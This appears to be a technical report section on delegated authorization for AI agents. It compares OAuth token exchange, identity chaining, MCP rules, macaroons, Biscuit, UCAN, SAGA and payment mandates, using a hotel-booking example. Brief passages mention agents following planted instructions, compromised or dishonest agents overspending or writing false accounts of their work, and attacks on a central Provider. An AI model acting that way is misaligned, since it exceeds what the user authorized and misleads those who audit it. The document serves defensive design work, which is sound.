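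### Crossing company boundaries

Three companies that have never met are unlikely to share an authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how an agent can use a token from its own company's server to get one from another company's. For the payment, it works like this:

1. The booking agent finds out which authorization server protects the payment agent.
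2. It sends the token it holds to the booking company's server and asks for a grant addressed to the payment company's server.
3. The booking company's server checks the token and returns a signed grant, which lasts 60 seconds in the draft's example.
4. The booking agent presents the grant to the payment company's server.
5. That server checks the signature with a public key it already trusts, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
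6. The booking agent calls the payment agent with the access token.

The assistant goes through the same steps to reach the booking agent.

Either server may change the information as it passes through. One company may identify Maya by her email address and the next by a customer number, and a server should remove details the other company doesn't need. The first server also has to verify that the agent isn't requesting more authority than its current token carries, the check missing from RFC 8693. The draft doesn't define a format for the translated information, so the companies must agree on what `hotel.pay` means. They must also agree on how to refer to Maya, because the payment company's server must refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject.

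The translation has a serious weakness. The payment company trusts the booking company's signing key, but it may have no relationship with the company that runs Maya's assistant, and it doesn't have to receive a signature from Maya or the assistant. If the booking company is dishonest, its server can sign a grant stating that Maya approved $380 when she approved nothing. The evidence of Maya's authority then comes from the company that is asking for her money. This is tolerable between firms with a contract and a way to settle disputes, but it seems too weak for payments between agents that found each other by reading cards.

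Each pair of companies also has to set up this trust in advance. If all 421 providers in the A2A directory wanted to deal with one another, they would need 88,410 such relationships.

The grant is a bearer token, so a thief could present it to the payment company's server. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making each grant short-lived and usable only once, and authenticating the agent that presents it. They recommend addressing each grant to only one server, so that the payment company can't reuse it at a third company. They also advise the payment company's server not to issue refresh tokens, which are long-lived credentials for getting new access tokens. With a refresh token, the booking agent could keep getting access to the payment agent after Maya cancelled her permission at the first company.

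A related draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), covers companies that already share a login provider. It lets an application exchange proof that a user has logged in, through the provider, for access to another company's service. That service's authorization server must already trust the provider for single sign-on. The arrangement, informally known as Cross-App Access, suits an employee whose firm manages all her accounts. If Maya were travelling for work, her employer's login provider could vouch for her to the firm's travel-booking service, so she wouldn't need to log in again. The arrangement is less useful to a private customer whose assistant, hotel booker and payment company have no provider in common.

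### Transaction tokens inside one company

After the payment agent accepts the request, it may call a fraud checker, a ledger and a bank gateway within its own company. Passing on the booking agent's access token would give them all a credential that outsiders can use. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a short-lived signed token that carries the user's identity, the identity of the calling software and the authorization details through a chain of internal calls. If the token contains the amount and the ledger checks the amount it receives against the token, a compromised fraud checker can't pass on $880 in place of $380.

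*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds one field for the agent that acts and another for the person or system that started it. This would let the payment company record the booking agent and Maya separately in its internal logs.

A transaction token should stay inside the company because it can reveal how the internal systems fit together. DeCock describes a proposed profile for internal services that have to call a partner. The service gives the transaction token to its own authorization server, which removes the internal details and issues a grant for the partner's server, as in identity chaining.

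### MCP's rules

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), revised on 28 July, mainly govern where a token may be used. When a client requests a token, it must name the server the token is for. The MCP server must check that any token it receives was meant for it, and it may not pass the client's token to another service. If the hotel database's MCP server needs data from an airline, it must get a separate token for the airline.

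mikehsu0618 (2026), in *Day 10｜Token Passthrough 實測*, simulated what happens when software forwards a token anyway. An engineer started a task, and an agent reused the engineer's token to query a log service. A service that checked the audience refused the call. When the simulated service accepted the wrong audience, the query succeeded, but the audit record named only the engineer. With a token issued for the log service, the query succeeded and the record kept the engineer, the agent and the software it ran on. The simulation covered seven cases and used no real MCP servers, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't show how often real servers break it.

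*Quarkus OAuth Token Exchange* (Eisele, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary services. Many implementations copy the incoming token through the whole chain and configure every service to accept it, so a leaked token works in far more places than its audience field suggests. Eisele's worked example instead exchanges the token before each call.

The MCP rules also have limits. Naming the MCP server in the request ties the token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), excluded servers that run on the user's computer, which were supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. A correct audience shows where a token may work, but not which agent is using it.

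### Turning Maya's words into limits

All these mechanisms require Maya's limits to be written in a form software can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this as part of a design with three tokens. The user's ID token, issued by an OpenID Connect login provider, identifies Maya. An agent-ID token describes the assistant and can list its capabilities and known limitations. The delegation token specifies what the assistant may do for her and when that permission ends. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.

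Maya signs the delegation token herself, whereas under RFC 8693 the authorization server signs it based on its own records. A service that checks her signature has direct evidence that she granted this permission, but Maya needs a private key and software that shows her what she is signing. The three tokens cover only the delegation from Maya to her assistant. The booking agent and the payment agent would need further evidence of what the assistant passed on.

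South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "book a hotel", from limits on resources, such as a particular account or folder. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources. Task limits are easier to state in plain language, but a model may misread them or follow planted instructions instead. South and colleagues therefore treat resource limits as the foundation and use language only to help create them. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the folders for one project but not those with financial records. A model turns these permissions into formal rules, the user corrects and approves the rules, and conventional software enforces them.

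Maya's request, "find me somewhere in Lisbon, under $600, by Friday", might become a rule with a city, a country, an amount and a deadline. If the model writes "US" as the country, she can catch the mistake before an agent books a room in Lisbon, Maine, but only if she reads the rule. To limit prompts, South and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about unusual or risky ones. They don't test how accurately models translate permissions into rules, leaving that to future work. This is a large omission, because a wrong rule will pass every later check once Maya has approved it.

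They also consider replacing the central login provider with verifiable credentials. An agent could then reveal only the facts a service needs, and no single provider would log every use. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing, cancelling and limiting tokens, and equivalent software would have to be built for credentials. They expect most deployments to combine the two.

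### Which documents are finished

An internet draft lapses after about six months unless its authors revise it, and anyone can submit one.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token exchange | RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Identity chaining between companies | Approved, and in the RFC Editor's queue on 21 August 2026 |
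| Parecki and colleagues | Identity assertion grant | Working-group draft of May 2026, with an expiry date of 22 November |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Transaction tokens | Working-group draft of July 2026, valid until 31 January 2027 |
| Raut | Transaction tokens for agents | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 6 October |
| Prasad and colleagues | Verifiable actor chains | Individual draft of June 2026, valid until 17 December |
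| McGuinness | Common format for actors | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| Model Context Protocol | Authorization for MCP | Revision of 28 July 2026 |

Identity chaining is the closest of the drafts to becoming a standard and is already in use. The IETF's approval text reports many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation of both drafts and matches each binding section to the code that implements it.

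The proposals for repairing actor chains are much less settled. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group on 1 June that he was tracking more than 70 links on agents and delegation. This was too much for one person to read, so he asked how the group should choose among the drafts. The group met again in September and scheduled more meetings for October, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard. A builder can rely on token exchange today, but should expect any format for verified chains to change.

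### What a central server gains and costs

A central server can enforce limits that no single token can express. If the assistant tries to give $400 each to two booking agents, the server handles both requests and, if it keeps a tally, can refuse the second because the total would exceed $600. Without a tally, it would approve both, because exchanging a token under RFC 8693 normally leaves the original valid. If the delegations pass through different companies' servers, each server may have only part of the total.

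Cancellation can also be quick. If Maya cancels at 10:01, the server can refuse all further exchanges, including any by the booking agent, whose token would otherwise last until 10:30. But RFC 8693 does not link old and new tokens, so cancelling Maya's starting token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. The payment token keeps working until 10:05 unless the payment agent checks with the server whether it is still valid.

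Companies can also build on software they already run. OAuth has been in use for nearly two decades, and many identity products support token exchange. An authorization server is therefore the easiest place to start for agents inside one company, or among a few firms that have contracts with each other.

The drawback is that a server has to respond at every hop. With identity chaining, the two hops in the Lisbon example take four requests to three companies' authorization servers. If each server is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available at once about 99.7% of the time. At least one would be down for a little over two hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for a single server. Designs that let an agent narrow its own token offline avoid these requests.

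The operator of a shared server would also learn which agents Maya uses, where she is going, what she will pay and when. Splitting the work among three companies reduces what each sees, but makes the payment company depend on the booking company's account of what Maya allowed. A shared server is also an unusually valuable target, because an intruder who steals its signing key can issue a token in any customer's name to any agent, and the token will pass the payment agent's checks.

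## Delegating through a chain of signed tokens

Some token formats let an agent add tighter limits to a token it holds and pass it on, so an authorization server doesn't have to issue a new token each time one agent delegates to another. Maya's assistant could turn her $600 permission into a $400 one without contacting anyone, and the payment agent could check the whole delegation chain from the data sent with the request.

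### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the best-known early design in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and a single code that protects the list. The code comes from HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key. Suppose the payment company issues a macaroon for Maya's account:

```
s0 = HMAC(K, "grant-17")
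s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 600")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "city = Lisbon, PT")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time <= Friday 18:00")
```

Only the payment company knows the root key K, and each result becomes the key for the next line. The assistant receives the identifier "grant-17", the three caveats and s3, but none of the earlier values. To narrow the macaroon, it adds a line of its own:

```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount <= 400")
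```

It then sends the booking agent the identifier, all four caveats and s4. The booking agent can add another caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the $400 caveat, because that would require s3, which it can't work out from s4. When the booking agent asks for a payment, the payment company recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s4, and checks that the request meets every caveat. If the assistant had added "amount <= 700" instead, it would not have raised the limit, because "amount <= 600" would still apply.

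A caveat can also require evidence from another service. The assistant might require a hotel registry to confirm that the hotel exists. The assistant creates a random key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one that the registry can read and one that the payment company can read. The registry checks the hotel and uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the payment company can verify even though it has no relationship with the registry. The caller must bind this second macaroon to the first before sending both. Otherwise, a dishonest service that received the registry's macaroon could use it to support a request of its own.

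Macaroons are fast. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for making an RSA signature. But anyone who checks a macaroon needs K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon with any limits, so only the payment company can check them. The booking agent can't tell whether the assistant has sent it a genuine macaroon until it has found a room and tries to pay.

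### Public keys in Biscuit and UCAN

Birgisson and colleagues also outlined a version with public keys. The holder creates a new key pair and signs a statement that contains the tighter limits and the new public key. The holder then gives the recipient this statement and the new private key, which the recipient can use to narrow the authority again. Anyone who knows the first public key can check the signatures in order, starting with that key.

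Biscuit, a token format that began at the hosting company Clever Cloud and is now an Eclipse Foundation project, works in much this way. The issuer signs the first block, and any holder can add more. According to the documentation for *biscuit-haskell-0.2.0.0*, these later blocks can only restrict the token, and a holder can seal it so that nobody can add more. The booking agent could check a Biscuit whose first block Maya signed as long as it had her public key, but the Biscuit would still be a bearer token.

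UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network) ties each delegation to a named recipient. A delegation contains the decentralized identifiers of its issuer and recipient, a command, a policy and an expiry time. Recipients use their own key pairs, so no private key travels with the token. To act, the last recipient signs a separate message called an invocation and supplies the chain of delegations as proof. Someone who stole the chain would also need that recipient's private key to use it.

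| Format | How a holder narrows it | Who can check it | Can a thief use a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Adds a caveat and computes a new code | The service that issued it | Yes, unless a caveat requires proof of a key |
| Biscuit | Adds a signed block | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes, unless a check requires proof of a key |
| UCAN | Signs a new delegation to a named recipient | Anyone who can find the parties' public keys | No, without the recipient's private key |

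Prakash criticises UCAN for depending on blockchains, producing tokens that grow quickly, and offering only flat permissions such as "file/read". These objections fit older versions better than the current one. The example in UCAN's delegation specification uses a `did:key` identifier, which needs no blockchain. Tokens now refer to one another by hash. A delegation's policy can also test details of a request, so the rule `["==", ".city", "Lisbon, PT"]` would restrict a booking to Lisbon.

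### Checking the Lisbon chain

Suppose that Maya and her assistant each sign a grant that names the recipient's public key, as in UCAN. With the signatures left out, Maya's grant looks like this:

```
{
  "from": "maya-key",
  "to": "assistant-key",
  "action": "hotel.pay",
  "city": "Lisbon, PT",
  "max_amount": "600.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The assistant's grant to the booking agent adds a `parent` field, which holds the hash of Maya's signed grant:

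```
{
  "from": "assistant-key",
  "to": "booking-key",
  "action": "hotel.pay",
  "city": "Lisbon, PT",
  "max_amount": "400.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z",
  "parent": "HASH_1"
}
```

The booking agent sends both grants with its signed request for $380. The payment agent then makes six checks.

1. It looks up the public key it has on file for Maya's account and uses it to verify the signature on her grant.
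2. It verifies each later grant with the key that the previous grant names as the recipient, here `assistant-key`.
3. It computes the hash of each grant and compares it with the `parent` field of the next one.
4. It confirms that every limit in a grant reappears in the next one, in the same or a tighter form.
5. It confirms that no grant expires later than its parent and that none has expired already.
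6. It verifies the signature on the request with the key named in the last grant, `booking-key`, and confirms that the request is within that grant's limits.

The assistant's grant passes, because $400 is less than $600 and the other limits are the same. The request passes too. The booking agent signed it on Wednesday morning, $380 is less than $400, and the payment agent's own records show that the hotel is in Lisbon. Three other grants that the assistant might have signed would fail:

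| Assistant's grant | Comparison with Maya's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $400, Lisbon, until Friday 18:00 | Lower amount, same city and deadline | Passes |
| $700, Lisbon, until Friday 18:00 | $100 above her limit | Fails check 4 |
| $400, any city, until Friday 18:00 | Drops her limit on the city | Fails check 4 |
| $400, Lisbon, until Saturday 12:00 | Outlives her permission by 18 hours | Fails check 5 |

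Programmers can easily get check 4 wrong. If the software goes through the fields of the assistant's grant and compares each with Maya's, it won't detect that the city is missing. It has to go through the fields of Maya's grant instead. It also has to convert amounts to numbers before comparing them, since "1000.00" comes before "600.00" in alphabetical order.

The check on Maya's key keeps out a stranger who creates a key pair and signs a grant over her account, even if every later signature in the stranger's chain is valid. If Maya cancels her grant and later signs a new one with the same limits, the hash prevents the booking agent from attaching its old $400 grant to Maya's new grant. UCAN's rules for HTTP require the receiver to compute the hashes itself, because a receiver that trusted the sender's hashes could accept authority that nobody had granted.

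Both sides sign every link in this chain. The assistant signed the grant to the booking agent, and the booking agent accepted it by signing the request. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines what happens when only the receiving side signs. Anyone who steals that side's key can then write a record that names any parent, including one that never delegated anything. In the paper's test of 30 tasks, a design with signatures from both sides rejected such a claim. The average task took 813 milliseconds with this evidence and 771 without it.

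Two internet drafts from September 2026 would standardise similar checks for OAuth. *Agent Delegation Chain* keeps OAuth's access tokens but links each one to its parent by hash and lets the receiver verify the chain offline. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in an HTTP header. Its verifiers must reject a chain that goes from $600 to $700 to $300, even though the last amount is below the first.

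### Deciding what counts as narrower

The comparison is simple when each limit has a type with a clear rule. A lower amount, an earlier deadline, or a list of cities with some removed is narrower. But comparing $400 with €380 requires an exchange rate, so the simplest rule is to reject any change of currency.

Free text has no such rule. Suppose Maya had allowed "a nice hotel in central Lisbon at a sensible price" and the assistant had passed on "a boutique hotel in Alfama for under $400". To check whether the assistant's text is narrower, the payment agent would need Alfama's location and the price Maya considers sensible. A language model could be used to judge this, but two companies' models might disagree, and a dishonest agent could word its grant to mislead them.

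Macaroons leave this problem to each service. In *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), Clever Cloud explains that a macaroon's caveat is basically a string of bytes, so every service has to design its own way to write and test conditions. Biscuit uses Datalog, a logic language made up of facts, rules and queries. The assistant could write its limits as three checks, with the amount in cents because Biscuit's Datalog has no decimal fractions:

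```
check if amount($a), $a <= 40000;
check if city("Lisbon, PT");
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-04T18:00:00Z;
```

The payment agent supplies the facts about the request, such as `amount(38000)`, and the Biscuit software tests every check in every block. The payment agent has to take the facts from a reliable source. If it copies the city from the booking agent's message, the booking agent can write "Lisbon" for a hotel in Porto.

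Biscuit therefore never has to decide whether one block is narrower than another. This is an advantage because no program can correctly compare every two sets of Datalog rules when the rules can refer to themselves. A block that allows $700 does no harm after one that allows $600, because a request for $650 still fails the earlier check. A request for $380 passes both checks, but the six-step procedure above would refuse it. Refusing seems better for payments, since an agent that signs a grant for more than it received is either faulty or dishonest. Testing every block suits more complicated conditions that nobody can compare reliably.

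### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) applies these ideas to MCP and A2A. For a single hop, its compact mode uses an ordinary signed JSON Web Token that lists the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. For longer chains, its chained mode is based on Biscuit. The software of the person who starts the task signs the first block, which also sets a maximum number of delegations, three by default. Each agent that delegates adds a block with the recipient, the tighter limits and a reason. Prakash specifies that the agent signs this block with its own key, whereas plain Biscuit uses one-time keys that don't identify the agent. The last agent can add a block with the cost and a hash of the result.

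Most users would not have to write Datalog. In AIP's simplest profile, they fill in values for the tools, budget, depth and expiry, and the software generates the checks. Maya's limit to Lisbon doesn't fit those four, so it would need the next profile, which allows more kinds of condition. The most advanced profile allows full Datalog but limits evaluation to 1,000 rounds, so that an attacker can't send a token that keeps the verifier busy indefinitely.

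Prakash built AIP in Python and Rust and tested it on one computer. A compact token is 356 bytes, and the Rust version verifies it in 0.049 milliseconds. In the Python version, a chain with one delegation, like the one from Maya through the assistant to the booking agent, is 832 bytes and takes 0.178 milliseconds to verify. A chain with five delegations is 2,196 bytes and takes 0.447 milliseconds. Prakash also ran a task in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task took 2.75 seconds on average, including 2.35 milliseconds for AIP. Creating a single RSA key pair took Birgisson and colleagues 54 milliseconds in 2014, so speed is no longer a strong reason for agents to prefer macaroons.

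AIP also rejected all 600 simulated attacks, but Prakash ran only six different attacks, 100 times each, and repeating the same check adds little evidence. Ordinary signed tokens were enough to stop four of the six, including attacks that used a forged token and an expired one. They missed a delegation beyond the maximum depth and a delegation with no stated reason, because they have no rules about either. AIP's rule about reasons is weak, since an agent can satisfy it by writing any word.

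A thief who copies a live token can still replay it until it expires, unless a further protection, such as a signature on each call, stops them. The budget is a ceiling for one token, and AIP doesn't track a running balance, so it won't detect two $380 payments by the booking agent under its $400 grant. AIP has no working way to cancel a token, so Prakash recommends lifetimes of less than an hour instead.

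The final block is the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that limiting an agent's authority doesn't show whether it carried out the task faithfully. They propose keeping a signed record of every agent's actions and having an auditor that includes a language model examine it afterwards. The auditor identified the responsible agent in 98% of their attacks.

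### Human Delegation Provenance

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) records who approved a task and which agents handled it, but does not enforce limits. In *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), the person's software signs a token that contains the person's identifier, a session number, an expiry time (24 hours later by default) and a scope. The scope contains a sentence about what the person wants and some typed fields, such as the permitted tools and whether agents may use the network. There is no field for a spending limit, so Maya's $600 limit would have to go into the sentence, and the payment company would need its own software to interpret it.

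Each agent that handles the task adds an entry, called a hop, with its name, the time and a summary of what it plans to do. The signature on a hop covers the original signature and all earlier hops. A receiver checks the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the hops, their signatures, the maximum number of hops and the session number. It can do this offline with the issuer's public key, the current time and the session number. A payment company that has never dealt with Maya's assistant has to get the session number from somewhere other than the token, which is awkward.

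A more serious weakness is that all signatures in version 0.1 use the issuer's key. If every agent has a copy of that key, any of them can forge Maya's approval. If only the issuer has it, every agent must contact the issuer to add a hop, and delegation no longer works offline. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop's signature doesn't prove which agent produced it and plans separate keys for version 0.2. An agent can also delete the latest hops, and the shortened chain still passes every check because the remaining signatures don't cover the deleted hops.

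Dalugoda estimates that a token with ten hops is 4 to 8 kilobytes long and takes less than 2 milliseconds to verify, but reports no benchmarks or attack tests. The largest of these tokens would exceed Apache's default limit once encoded for an HTTP header. The sender can include a reference instead, but then the receiver has to fetch the token from a server.

### SAGA

SAGA, a security architecture from Northeastern University, controls which agents may contact each other. Syros, Suri and colleagues first described it in *SAGA* (2025) and presented a later version at the NDSS security conference in 2026. It relies on a central service, the Provider, where people register themselves and their agents. For the Lisbon payment, it would work as follows.

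1. The payment agent's owner gives the Provider a contact policy and a supply of one-time public keys. The policy might let the booking company's agents make contact ten times.
2. The booking agent asks the Provider for permission to contact the payment agent. The Provider checks the policy, supplies the payment agent's address and a single one-time key, and deducts one from the allowance.
3. The booking agent connects to the payment agent, and the two use their keys to compute a shared secret.
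4. The payment agent creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. It encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it to the booking agent.
5. The booking agent attaches the token to each request. When the token runs out, it needs another one-time key.

The maximum number of requests per token determines how often agents have to contact the Provider. With a maximum of 10, an agent that makes 100 requests needs ten tokens, and with a maximum of 100 it needs one. But a higher maximum also lets an attacker who takes over the booking agent send more requests before the Provider's next check.

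Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight attacks. It blocked seven of them, including the use of a stolen token and an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. In the eighth, an approved agent turned malicious, and SAGA could only limit how long that agent kept its access. For the timing tests, the researchers assumed that the two agents and the Provider were on three different continents and allowed ten requests per token. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and 6 minutes. For the conference version, they used two automated verification tools to prove that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their communication secret. They also measured a capacity of about 270 million agents.

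SAGA's tokens don't form a chain in which each token narrows the authority granted by the one before. A token would show the payment agent that the booking agent may contact it, but it contains nothing about Maya or her $400. SAGA could control contact between agents while a signed chain carried the evidence of Maya's permission. Syros and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection from their goals.

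They also assume that the Provider follows the rules. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom also worked on SAGA, drop that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They show that an attacker who controls part of the Provider can register users without checking that they are human, give an agent more one-time keys than its allowance, or silently ignore an order to shut an agent down. The strongest defence makes several copies of the Provider agree on every operation, but it handles only about 1% as many requests as the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the original speed, and having selected agents send test requests keeps about 85%. These two faster methods detect misbehaviour only after it starts.

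### Signed chains and server-issued tokens

With a signed chain, the agents can make both delegations in the Lisbon example without the four server requests that identity chaining takes. The payment agent still needs a stored copy of Maya's public key, and somebody still has to track the total spent. One payment agent could catch overspending by keeping a tally for each of her grants, but two payment companies that don't share records could not. *Provable Authority* (2026) goes back to a central record to track the total. Its protocol reserves part of the total limit before each action and then issues a credential that works only once.

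The operator of a shared authorization server sees every delegation, whereas a signed chain has no central observer. But a chain reveals more to the agents that receive it. The booking agent has to see Maya's original grant to check the assistant's authority, so it learns that she would pay $600, even though the assistant let it spend only $400. It could then pass the higher figure on to hotels. A server could issue a token that mentions only the $400.

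A server can also replace one token with another of similar size, while a signed chain grows with every delegation. AIP adds 340 to 380 bytes per delegation, which matters little for short chains. Post-quantum signatures are much larger, so with them the added size would matter even for short chains.

The signed chain's main weakness is that it is hard to cancel. If Maya cancels at 10:01 on Wednesday, an authorization server can end the agents' access within minutes, but the signed chain stays valid until 18:00 on Friday, almost 56 hours later, unless the payment agent receives notice of the cancellation. UCAN lets anyone earlier in the chain sign a cancellation, but its revocation specification advises relying on expiry times first, because a computer can check them offline. If each grant lasted an hour at most, as Prakash recommends, Maya's software would have to sign at least 56 grants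 to cover the same period, and a device or service with access to her private key would have to stay online until Friday evening.

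## Recording what a person approved

Every check on a delegation chain relies on Maya's original grant. That grant starts as a message to her assistant, and software has to turn the message into a mandate. A mandate is a signed statement of what the assistant may buy or do, with limits that other companies' software can check.

### From a chat message to a mandate

Suppose Maya writes, "Find me somewhere quiet in Lisbon for under $600, and get it sorted by Friday."

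| In the message | In the mandate | What the software had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The account she typed it from | Maya's signature | Which key counts as hers |
| The chat she typed it in | The assistant's public key | Which agent may use the mandate |
| "somewhere" | Action: pay for a hotel | A hotel, not a holiday flat |
| "in Lisbon" | City: Lisbon, PT | Portugal, not Maine |
| "under $600" | Maximum: 600.00 USD | The whole stay with tax, not each night |
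| "by Friday" | Expiry: 4 December 2026, 18:00 UTC | Book by then, not arrive by then |
| "quiet" | Nothing | Whether to drop it |

The message is poor evidence because the assistant's operator keeps the chat log and could edit it. Anyone with Maya's public key can check the mandate, but the mandate's limits would all allow a room above a nightclub.

The software could replace "quiet" with something measurable, such as a guest rating of at least 8 out of 10 for quietness. The payment agent would then need a ratings source it trusts, and a new hotel with no reviews would not qualify. Alternatively, the assistant could search first, show Maya three hotels and have her sign that list. This seems better when she has a few minutes, because she judges what counts as quiet and the payment agent only has to compare names. If all three sell out, the assistant has to ask her again.

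Maya also needs a key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes using a passkey, the key pair that a phone or computer already uses to log in without a password. A website normally sends the device a random challenge to sign, but in this design the challenge is the mandate's hash, so existing devices work unchanged. The mandate also states whether the agent may delegate further and which actions need fresh approval. Because the passkey signs only a hash, Maya relies on other software to show her what the mandate contains.

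### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Signed approval is most developed in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, with version 0.2 in April 2026. Two working groups there are continuing to standardise it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August.

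AP2 uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what Maya agreed to buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money what she agreed to pay. A closed mandate is final and covers one cart at one price. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may choose. If Maya is present, she approves closed mandates:

1. The assistant fills a cart, and the hotel signs a record of it, called the checkout.
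2. The assistant drafts both mandates and puts the checkout's hash in each.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, shows Maya the mandates and asks for her consent, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs them with Maya's key or with a key that belongs to the assistant's provider.
5. The credential provider, such as her digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
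6. The hotel compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token is for this purchase.
7. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts.

If Maya will be away, she approves open mandates beforehand, and these must name the assistant's public key. When the assistant finds a suitable room, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The hotel and the credential provider check that the purchase is within her limits. Either can also return an error that brings Maya back to approve the final cart.

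The choice of signing key in step 4 matters in a dispute. If the assistant's provider signed, the mandate proves only that the provider vouched for Maya's consent, which won't help much if her dispute is with the provider.

For the Lisbon hotel, the limits in the open Payment Mandate might look like this, with `HOTELS` standing for a list of hotels:

```
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 60000 },
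  { "type": "payment.execution_date", "not_after": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z" },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [ HOTELS ] }
]
```

Version 0.2 has no standard way to limit a mandate to one city. An open Checkout Mandate can restrict merchants and items, with items identified by product code. A company can define a new kind of limit, but a checker that doesn't recognise it must refuse the mandate. Until hotels and wallet providers agree on a "city" limit, Maya would have to sign a list of hotels.

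The units are also easy to get wrong. The rules for `amount_range` require whole cents, so $600 is written as 60000, but the example beside them has a maximum of 100.50. The example for a separate budget limit uses dollars, so a developer who copied 60000 into the budget field might authorise $60,000.

AP2 also provides only weak protection against double spending. The shopping agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it receives a rejection of the first. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. This leaves much of the enforcement to the shopping agent, even though AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker.

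The privacy design is better. The $600 limit is in the Payment Mandate, so the hotel needn't see it unless it processes its own payments. The assistant can also hide the other hotels on Maya's list, using a token format from an IETF draft on delegation. Payment companies receive the checkout's hash and could try to work out what Maya bought by hashing likely carts. To prevent this, AP2 specifies that merchants should sign the checkout with a randomised algorithm such as ECDSA, or add a salt.

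Version 0.2 doesn't support delegation from one agent to another. The documentation calls it conceptually possible but outside the specification's scope. Maya's booking agent couldn't use her open mandate, because the mandate names the assistant's key. The booking agent could still find the room and pass the hotel's signed checkout back to the assistant, which would sign the purchase. To let the booking agent buy directly, the companies would have to add their own delegation chain.

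Merchants can adopt AP2 through Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers catalogues and checkouts. The 25 August 2026 version of UCP activates AP2 mandates only if both the merchant and the shopping platform list them as supported. A platform that wants a mandate for every purchase must therefore refuse merchants that don't list them. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 and built their own to study it.

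### Mastercard and Visa

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and designed it to work with AP2 and other protocols. It has two modes. In the immediate mode, the user confirms the final purchase and the agent only forwards the two-layer record. In the autonomous mode, the user sets limits and names the agent's key, and the agent adds a third layer for the purchase it chooses. The Paypers reports that the merchant can then judge whether to ask the user for further confirmation.

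Mastercard published the specification and an initial reference implementation as open source, according to PPC Land. The Verifiable Intent project warns that its references to payment regulations are not claims of compliance. At launch, Mastercard planned to add the system to its Agent Pay service within months. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* lists Fiserv, IBM and Checkout.com among the supporters.

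Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, addresses a different problem, which is how a merchant's website can tell a shopping agent from a malicious bot. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent signs its web request using RFC 9421 and the merchant verifies the signature. The merchant also checks the agent against Visa's registry of approved agents. According to VentureBeat, the agent sends its intention to browse or buy, data on whether the consumer already has an account with the merchant and, optionally, payment details. Visa limited the first phase to its own network.

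A hotel that relied on this signature would have Visa's approval of the agent, but no evidence of Maya's $600 limit.

| System | Who signs | Who checks | If the person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The person or the agent's provider, and the agent when it buys alone | Merchant, credential provider, payment processor | The agent signs a purchase within the open mandates |
| Verifiable Intent | The person, and the agent when it buys alone | Merchant and payment companies | The agent adds a layer within the person's limits |
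| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | Merchant or its web infrastructure provider | The merchant makes the same check of the agent |

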